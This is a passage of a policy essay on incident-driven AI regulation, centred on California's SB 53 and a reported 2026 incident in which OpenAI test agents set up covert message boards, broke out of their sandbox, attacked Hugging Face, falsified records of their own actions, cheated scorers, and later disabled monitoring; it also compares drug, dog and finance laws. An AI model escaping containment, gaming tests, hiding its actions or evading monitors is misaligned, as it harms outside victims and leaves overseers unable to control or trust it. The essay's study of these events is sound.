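Definitions based on output, product, purpose and capability also require different evidence. Anyone can look at an output, and a regulator can often identify a product from its advertising. Purpose is harder to prove, because a company will rarely admit that it built an app to make fake nude images of strangers. Somebody has to test the system to establish a capability, and the result may change with the next software update.

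Drafters can combine the approaches. Under the EU's final law, a regulator looks first at the output, then at the provider's purpose and, if the purpose test isn't met, at its safeguards. This avoids most of the errors in the table, but the regulator must prove several things, while a simple ban on an output would require proof of only one. Cuatrecasas notes that the final text describes the conditions in more detail than either draft.

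Lawmakers still have good reason to keep rules narrow. A telemarketer can easily tell whether its calls use an AI voice and whether the people it calls have agreed. Courts can apply such a rule without deciding what counts as deception or satire. In 2024 California passed a broader law restricting deceptive fakes of candidates in online and other media, and a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 for violating freedom of speech. The EU's negotiators had similar concerns and agreed to frame their bans narrowly to avoid catching harmless systems. The recitals describe the result as "closely tailored" to protect free expression.

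Narrow wording also helps a proposal to pass. Finland complained in February about delay, and a ban on every degrading picture would have given other governments more to argue about. Legislators can fill the gaps later, but how easily depends on who has the power to do so. The FCC extended a 32-year-old law by interpreting one word, whereas the EU would have to amend the Act again to cover the bikini pictures.

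## Frontier AI: how thresholds set in advance met the first serious incident

In the earlier cases, lawmakers wrote most of the rules after something had gone wrong. California wrote its law on frontier models before any serious incident, so legislators had to imagine which accidents companies should report. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, without any human telling them to. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", but a California official told legislators that the company did not have to report it.

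### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. They would also have had to tell the attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours. An event that hurt nobody could count as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, for instance because a model had acted without a user's request or because technical controls had failed.

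OpenAI and much of the industry opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual step for a state bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In a message quoted by KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

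Newsom then set up an expert working group. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, around those recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor. SB 53 dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry. The threshold for a catastrophe became stricter, however, changing from more than 100 deaths in an earlier draft to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final law.

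No accident prompted SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists as its reasons the working group's report, testimony at hearings and recent advances in what models can do.

SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to publish the results. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains this approach as a way to avoid both legislating too early, which may entrench bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law is supposed to produce the evidence that later laws will need, so it matters a lot which events companies must report.

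New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the bill described incidents much as SB 1047 did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but its duties start in January 2027, so they did not apply to the break-in. Ziosi and colleagues also count Illinois among the states that have taken up SB 53's approach.

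### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. Tens of thousands of agents worked on separate tasks, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

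Most of the trouble began with tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents looked for ways to fool the software that scored them. OpenAI first said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They believed that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents read the other agents' messages and refused to take part.

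Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The agents had obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

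METR's evidence is unusually good for an AI incident, though it has limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read, so they relied for much of the analysis on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI drew on METR's findings for its own report, so the agreement between the two accounts is not fully independent confirmation.

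### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the section on penalties does not mention them.

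Four kinds of event count. The law attaches conditions to all of them, but the 50-person threshold belongs to only one.

| Event | Condition | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | "Death or bodily injury" | No known injury, and no reported theft of weights |
| Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The right kind of conduct, but far too little known harm |
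| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | "Death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| "Deceptive techniques" that subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring" | Outside a test designed to elicit them, and showing "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer.

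Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. The break-in fits the last two descriptions well, but it did not cause damage on the scale the law requires. A fall in a company's share price would not count toward the $1 billion, because the law excludes lost equity value.

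A single injury is enough to make a loss-of-control incident reportable. If the agents had disrupted a hospital's computers in the same way and one patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it to the state. The agents' behaviour and the failure of OpenAI's controls could have been identical in both cases, but OpenAI would have had to report only the hospital incident.

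The deception clause is the only one that does not depend on actual harm, and it is harder to dismiss. METR found that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, they had succeeded in falsifying some parts, always on a small scale. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test's scorer, which is not obviously part of its "controls or monitoring". But a developer also uses these records to see what its agents have done, so an agent that falsifies them can hide its actions from the developer too.

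The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception clause, and it covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported more broadly that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But ExploitGym was meant to test whether models could hack assigned targets, and deceiving OpenAI was not part of the exercise. The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law sets no numerical threshold for that increase.

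At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He was almost certainly right about the three clauses that require harm. But he spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, and a regulator who read them could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion on deception. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the reporting duty applied at all. It does not cover models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI did not say in its statements on the incident how much computation went into the models.

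A later incident may fit the deception clause better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to California's complaint as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If this happened in ordinary use, the exception for tests would not apply. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries starting in January 2027.

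### What a report would have added

SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in if the models were large enough. Agents acted without a user's request, technical controls failed, and OpenAI regards the result as evidence of a more dangerous kind of system. Much of the gap therefore exists because legislators chose in 2025 to require actual harm in most cases. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, though Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law.

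A duty to report would have changed little in the case of the July attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident one day after it connected the attack to its test, about two weeks before a 15-day deadline would have expired.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. Reporting the problem then might have mattered more, because an outside official could have learned of it about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI could not report a pattern its staff had not yet recognised. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July still did not understand how significant the messages were.

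The stronger argument for a lower threshold is that incidents can go undisclosed. California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed any containment failures. The others may have had none, or may not have disclosed them. The state cannot find out which under SB 53, because a company can repeatedly lose control of a model without causing a reportable injury.

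On the other hand, 80 reports from one company could include many trivial ones, and a small office might miss the serious case among them. Thresholds exist partly to prevent that, but this threshold sorts incidents mostly by their outcomes, which depend a lot on luck.

SB 53 has other duties that could apply. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and can be fined for not following it. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law's detailed transparency reports would not have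 helped, because a developer must publish them only when it makes a model available to others, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the attack.

The law's built-in review will not fix the gap by itself either. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine who must report. The required review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what they must report.

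### The response from July to December

Many researchers had predicted that governments would act only after a real accident. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that some had spoken of needing a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident.

Unlike the earlier warnings, the Hugging Face attack had an outside victim. One day before OpenAI took responsibility for it, the company had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. In April, according to KQED, Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system at a researcher's request, then did more than the task required. LawAI, a legal research institute, mentions earlier findings by METR that models routinely cheated on METR's hardest tests. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the Hugging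 Face attack was new and asks why it had such an effect. The victim cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack was also larger than the earlier escapes, but another company's complaint to the police is harder to dismiss as something that matters only to researchers.

State attorneys general acted first, using powers they already had. In early August a group of 15, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve all material about the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They also demanded that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until it could meet their safety conditions. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*,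 from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model. That is misleading, because the danger arose before any release, and a rule that applies only to released products would not cover it.

On 22 August, news outlets reported that OpenAI wanted California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Chen, 2026). The request was unexpected because the company had opposed the law, as *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out. OpenAI may have changed its mind after seeing what its models could do. It was facing the costs of extra safeguards anyway, so it would benefit from a stricter law that bound its competitors too. The request left little time to amend the law, because the legislature's session ended on 31 August and the next one opens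 on 7 December. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed, among other things, to get the government enough information about serious incidents.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had meanwhile opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. He sued on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, an old legal idea covering activities that endanger the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and then withheld information from his investigators. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

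Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. It could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

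The incident led to a Senate hearing and to bills in the House of Representatives. One, nicknamed the "kill switch" bill, concerns the power to shut AI systems down. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, put forward another. Neither had become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed both houses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

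Federal criminal law does not fit the case well either. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access computers without permission, and no person at OpenAI directed the agents to Hugging Face. The head of Hugging Face said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

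| Response | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demands and an investigation by other states | Existing powers, including consumer protection law | No new rule |
| OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 | None | Still a proposal |
| California's lawsuit | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Pending |
| House bills | Would need to pass both houses | Not law |
| OpenAI's pauses | Voluntary | Over |

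OpenAI made the fastest practical changes. It locked away the main model involved, paused some training of models intended for release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. It stopped work on its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, which suggests the first repairs had not been enough. By November it was training frontier models without live internet access, according to its statement *Managing frontier AI risk*.

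No law required any of this, and OpenAI can reverse it. SB 53 partly remedies this by allowing penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks a promise in its published framework. The developer may still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### What the proposals would change

The responses closely follow what happened in July, covering agents that break into other companies, tests that developers run without safeguards, and the power to shut a system down.

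The power to shut the agents down would probably have helped least. The agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July and began the main attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, nearly a week after the attack had wound down, so nobody would have known to shut the agents down in time to stop it. A shutdown might have protected OpenAI's own research computers, which the agents were still attacking on 19 July.

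Earlier detection looks more useful. OpenAI had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on this test. It estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably makes them look better than they are, since OpenAI improved them after studying this incident. Even so, a rule requiring monitoring during internal tests would address the failure more directly than a shutdown power alone.

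The states' demand to stop the testing involves a harder trade-off. Developers turn off safeguards to learn what a model could do if someone else got around them. If they stop such tests, they may release a model without knowing how well it can hack. OpenAI later found that its normal product instructions and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Developers may therefore be able to keep some protection without giving up the test, though the results could be less informative if the model holds back. Better isolation avoids that problem, but OpenAI had thought its isolation was good enough.

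A rule about test environments would also not address one suspected cause. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded cheating, and that cheating became more complex and more frequent during that run. A model with the same tendencies could cause trouble after release, when it has real access to customers' systems.

A model can also be dangerous without escaping. A criminal could use a capable model to attack a hospital, or a terrorist could use one to help make a biological weapon. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer cannot switch off their copies. SB 53, the 2025 law, includes weapons and unsupervised cyberattacks in its definition of catastrophic risk, so it is in some ways broader than the proposals that followed the accident.

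### Ordinary security failures and competition with China

Some critics think the incident calls for better computer security more than for new AI laws, and OpenAI's own account contains good evidence for this view. The agents used login details that people had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May but had not passed them to the right people. The company had good monitoring but did not switch it on. An experienced security manager would recognise all of these failures from incidents that had nothing to do with AI.

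This explains why the controls failed, but not why 700 agents were testing them. A person chooses the target in an ordinary break-in, but here the agents chose it themselves, divided up the work and used previously unreported flaws. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security employee, told KQED that the problem is "really difficult" to defend against. Better passwords and alerts would have made the attack less likely, but a developer that relies on them alone has to secure every possible entry point against agents that rarely give up.

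The security diagnosis does not necessarily lead to lighter regulation either. Bonta's lawsuit depends on it, because a court can more easily hold OpenAI responsible under existing laws if the attack followed from familiar mistakes than if no one could have predicted it.

Other opponents of strict rules fear that American companies would lose ground to China. President Trump made a similar argument in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He said the country was in a race with its adversaries and its companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation. The objection has some force against long pauses, because a pause at one American company does not stop developers elsewhere.

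This argument is much weaker against a duty to report. Writing to a state office within 15 days takes some staff time but does not delay a training run. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a far greater burden, and the company imposed them on itself after an attack that its own monitoring might have caught early.

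## Whether rules made after incidents target the right risks

The bills that followed the attack on Hugging Face mostly deal with similar events. This focus makes sense only if such events will cause much of the future harm. Critics of incident-led rules doubt this, while supporters reply that rules written without an incident are often worse. Testing either claim requires defining the "right" risks independently of how shocking the last failure was.

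### Coverage and precision

Coverage is the share of expected harm that falls inside a rule. Expected harm is the probability of each kind of harm times its severity, summed over a fixed period. Precision is the share of the regulated activity that carries the risk, so a rule with low precision burdens many people whose systems were never dangerous.

Suppose a country's public agencies run 1,000 automated systems, and a machine-learning fraud model has wrongly cut off several hundred families. All the figures in this example are invented.

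| Systems | Number | Dangerous ones | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning fraud models | 50 | 20 | €30 million |
| Fixed formulas that can stop or reclaim payments | 150 | 60 | €60 million |
| Everything else, such as appointment scheduling | 800 | 8 | €10 million |

Parliament considers three rules. Each would cost €100,000 a year for every system it covers and would halve the harm those systems cause.

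| Rule covers | Coverage | Precision | Annual cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning fraud models | 30% | 40% | €5 million | €15 million |
| Fraud models and payment formulas | 90% | 40% | €20 million | €45 million |
| All automated systems | 100% | 9% | €100 million | €50 million |

The first rule fits the scandal best, but the second has a larger net benefit despite its higher cost. The third covers everything but costs twice as much as the harm it prevents.

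A narrow rule can also push harm into uses it does not cover. Suppose agencies respond to the first rule by replacing some fraud models with fixed formulas that cause twice as much harm. If the replaced models caused €10 million of the €30 million in harm, the formulas cause €20 million. The rule halves the harm from the remaining models from €20 million to €10 million, so the total is still €30 million.

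Coverage also doesn't show whether a rule's duties are effective. A rule that requires human involvement could cover all the harm but prevent little of it, as Michigan's wrong fraud findings suggest.

### Two drug disasters

US drug law offers some of the best evidence on post-crisis rules, because a second disaster tested the law that followed the first. In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, in liquid form. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, which the law did not require it to test. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) puts the death toll at 105.

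Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration helped recover almost all of the 240 gallons. They could seize the product only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which falsely implied it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", selling it would have been legal.

Congress passed a new drug law in June 1938, after the bill had been stuck there for five years. The bill predated the poisonings, but they sped up its passage and led Congress to add a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Photographs of one child victim circulated, and FDA officials used the moment to argue for licensing all new drugs, according to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency.

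A narrow rule banning diethylene glycol in medicines would have addressed the cause of all 105 deaths but prevented few later ones. Congress instead addressed the lack of safety testing, which had also allowed the sale of drugs that did their damage more slowly. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, had used the publicity to draw attention to several of these less visible dangers. Dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, had caused deaths and blindness for years, and cinchophen, a rheumatism drug, had fatally damaged people's livers.

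The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia around 1960. Ballentine credits the 1938 section with preventing a similar disaster in the United States. The Cato Institute (2024) gives it less credit, noting that the FDA learned of the birth defects at the same time as the public and that the company then withdrew its application voluntarily.

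Both accounts can be right. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked the company for more safety data, and the delay kept thalidomide off the general market until doctors abroad discovered the danger. The rule helped even though nobody at the FDA had foreseen the harm. But it barely restricted experimental use, and the company had already given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients. Some children were born with defects as a result.

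Congress responded in 1962 with a much stronger law. Previously a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected, but now the FDA had to approve it first. Companies also had to show that their drugs worked, although, as *New Rules for New Drugs* observes, nobody had questioned whether thalidomide did. Thalidomide was therefore not evidence for this requirement, which may still have been a good idea because a useless drug can keep a patient from taking an effective one. Fewer new drugs reached the market after 1962, and economists still disagree about how much of the decline the law caused.

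### Dogs and company accounts

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 defines much of the danger by how a dog looks. In May of that year, a pit bull terrier badly injured Rukhsana Khan, a six-year-old girl in Bradford. According to Sociology Lens' *Dangerous Dogs Revisited*, her case followed other attacks on children, and the government and the opposition both supported emergency legislation. The Act took effect on 12 August and restricted four types of dog, including the pit bull. In *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?*, Lodge and Hood (2002) compared dog laws in several Western European countries and found that, under the right political conditions, even a single bite can leave politicians with a "forced choice".

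Restricting four types of dog gives low coverage, because other types bite far more people in total. Its precision is also doubtful, since many pit bulls never attack anyone. *Responses to the issue of status dogs* (Harding, 2022), citing Lodge and Hood's work, reports that enforcement became "patchy" after a vigorous start. Owners could also switch to powerful dogs not on the list. One such type, the American XL bully, became popular and killed several people before the government restricted it in 2023.

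The rate of hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 may still have made a difference, because people's habits and the number of dogs also changed, but the rise is hard to explain if the Act covered most of the risk. In 2008 the Court of Appeal called the Act "a notoriously ill-conceived statute" (quoted in *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*, 2025).

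Another part of the Act, which works better in principle, punishes the owner of any dog that is dangerously out of control, whatever the breed. At first it applied mainly in public places, but in 2014 Parliament extended it to private homes, where dogs attack many young children. Legislators could have relied on this offence and dropped the list. According to Faunalytics' *'Dangerous' Dogs*, they kept it partly because the listed dogs can be strong and unpredictable, and partly because changing the minds of the public and the media would be difficult.

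The US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act almost unanimously in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. In 2005 the legal scholar Roberta Romano called its main provisions "quack corporate governance". She argued that most of the research available in 2002 did not support them, and that their advocates had been promoting them long before the scandals. Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that Congress had better evidence than Romano suggested.

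Later research has not settled the dispute. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in 2014 and found that financial reporting seemed to have improved and that the Act's costs, which fell hardest on small companies, had come down. But the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak, and they could not say whether its benefits exceeded its costs. Researchers could not answer that question after twelve years, even with audited accounts from thousands of companies, so a quick verdict on an AI rule is unlikely.

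### Oil, nuclear power and finance

*Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of essays and ten case studies, examines what governments did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. It takes up the idea that new regulation follows tragedies, which *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) had described as a common belief among scholars, but which few had tested. The book's last chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), gives counterexamples. Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have led to no significant regulatory change, and Congress created a programme against acid rain in 1990 without a preceding crisis. That programme dealt with slow, diffuse harm, and power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than half over the next twenty years.

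The book cannot show how often crises lead to good rules, because its editors chose cases in which some regulatory change had usually followed. It is better evidence on what separates real reform from cosmetic reform. According to an earlier talk on the project, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), governments do more if they have already invested in a reform that opponents blocked. They also do more if the harm is severe, has clear villains and victims, and seems close to home, or if several crises come in a row. Reform often takes a decade or longer.

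Reforms after oil spills have had mixed results. Large tanker spills became much rarer after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the Exxon Valdez disaster, though they had been declining since the 1970s. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and caused an enormous spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The US government broke up the agency that both policed offshore drilling and collected revenue from it, but Congress passed no general offshore safety law. Balleisen listed the response as possibly limited or cosmetic.

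In response to the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany sped up the closure of its own nuclear power stations, and electricity companies replaced much of the lost output with coal. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The estimate depends on a model of which power stations would otherwise have run. If it is even roughly right, the policy removed a small risk of a terrible accident but caused deaths every year that hardly anyone noticed.

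These cases suggest that a post-crisis rule works best when it addresses the mechanism behind the failure and an agency can enforce it, as with the 1938 drug law. It also helps if people worked on the proposal before the crisis. The Dangerous Dogs Act, by contrast, was drafted in weeks and restricted dogs that looked like the culprit. However, Romano's objection to Sarbanes–Oxley suggests that an old proposal may simply be one that its supporters never managed to justify.

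### Learning from accidents or from forecasts

People who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In May 2026 OpenAI's staff saw an agent using an improvised message board, and after the attack on Hugging Face this looked like an obvious warning. At the time it was one odd observation among many. A rule that made companies investigate every such oddity could catch most real warnings, but the vast majority of investigations could be false alarms.

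The next failure may also come from a different risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital against risky loans and treated US government-backed bonds as among the safest assets. In 2023, Silicon Valley Bank held many of these bonds when rising interest rates cut their value, and it collapsed after its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

Slow harms may never produce an incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 recorded AI incidents that involved children, warns that dependency, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional problems rarely lead to a single reportable event. None of the records contains a child's own account. A legislature that waits for incidents would probably do more about chatbots that discuss suicide than about chatbots that gradually replace a lonely teenager's friends, even if the second problem affected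 far more people.

Supporters of learning from accidents can reply that analysis misses risks too. Before 1979, nuclear safety analysts had concentrated on large pipe breaks. That year, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a small valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments reduced the emergency cooling, so part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators recognised the problem in time. That near miss could have taught almost the same lesson, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island's operators. After the accident, regulators demanded better training and control rooms, the industry set up an organisation to share experience between plants, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades.

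An accident can also get a sound proposal passed after opponents have blocked it, and passing it for an emotional reason does not make it worse. The 1937 poisonings ended a long delay to the drug bill, and the Exxon Valdez spill ended an even longer deadlock over oil spill legislation.

Lawmakers who don't wait for incidents usually rely on judgment rather than careful measurement. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's risk levels rest on an "abstract risk assessment" by the EU's legislators and the Commission. They judged which uses were dangerous without statistics on how much harm each one causes. Rules based on forecasts can also have poor coverage. California's legislators wrote SB 53 before any serious incident had occurred, and the first one fell outside three of the law's four reporting categories.

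The objections are therefore strongest against rules based on an incident's surface features, such as a breed of dog or a type of app, and weaker when lawmakers use the incident to find the mechanism that caused the harm and then look for it elsewhere. With the latter approach, the Dutch parliament would have responded to the childcare scandal by looking for every system that turns small errors into ruinous debts, whether or not it used machine learning.

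### What AI incident databases can measure

The argument is hard to settle by counting AI incidents and checking how many a given rule covers, because the public databases that collect incidents define them differently. The best known are the volunteer-supported AI Incident Database; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries; and AIAAIC, which also collects controversies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions with those in several laws. The last column below applies each definition to a driverless car that enters a closed motorway lane without hurting anyone.

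| Source | Main test | Closed-lane example |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Incident, if somebody was nearly harmed |
| OECD monitor | Actual harm, with a separate category for hazards | Hazard |
| AIAAIC | Sudden public event that causes or could cause harm | Incident |
| EU AI Act | Listed serious harms | Not a serious incident |

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. Waymo's eleven closed-lane entries could count as one incident or eleven. Robodebt's wrongful calculation reached 400,000 people, but a database could record it as a single entry, the same as a report of a rude chatbot.

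In the first half of 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). The OECD's software groups news stories in four-day windows, so it may count an article published a week after the first reports as a new incident.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted 54,386 incidents in hundreds of millions of English and Chinese news articles. It grouped articles as one incident only if every article matched every other. A looser rule, which linked articles through chains of matches, merged more than 260,000 reports into a single "incident". The strict rule sometimes split one incident into several, turning 351 known incidents into 476. If it did so equally often in the full collection, the true number would be nearer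 40,000. The software also assigned each incident one of the AI Act's risk levels, but it agreed with human experts in only 54% of test cases.

### Press reports and missing denominators

The second problem is that most entries start as news stories, which a shared definition would not change. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a harm must pass to enter a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge that it fits their definition. Because the chances of passing each filter multiply, small differences at each stage become large overall. An incident with a 90% chance at each filter has about a 53% chance of passing all six, while one with a 50% chance at each has less than 2%.

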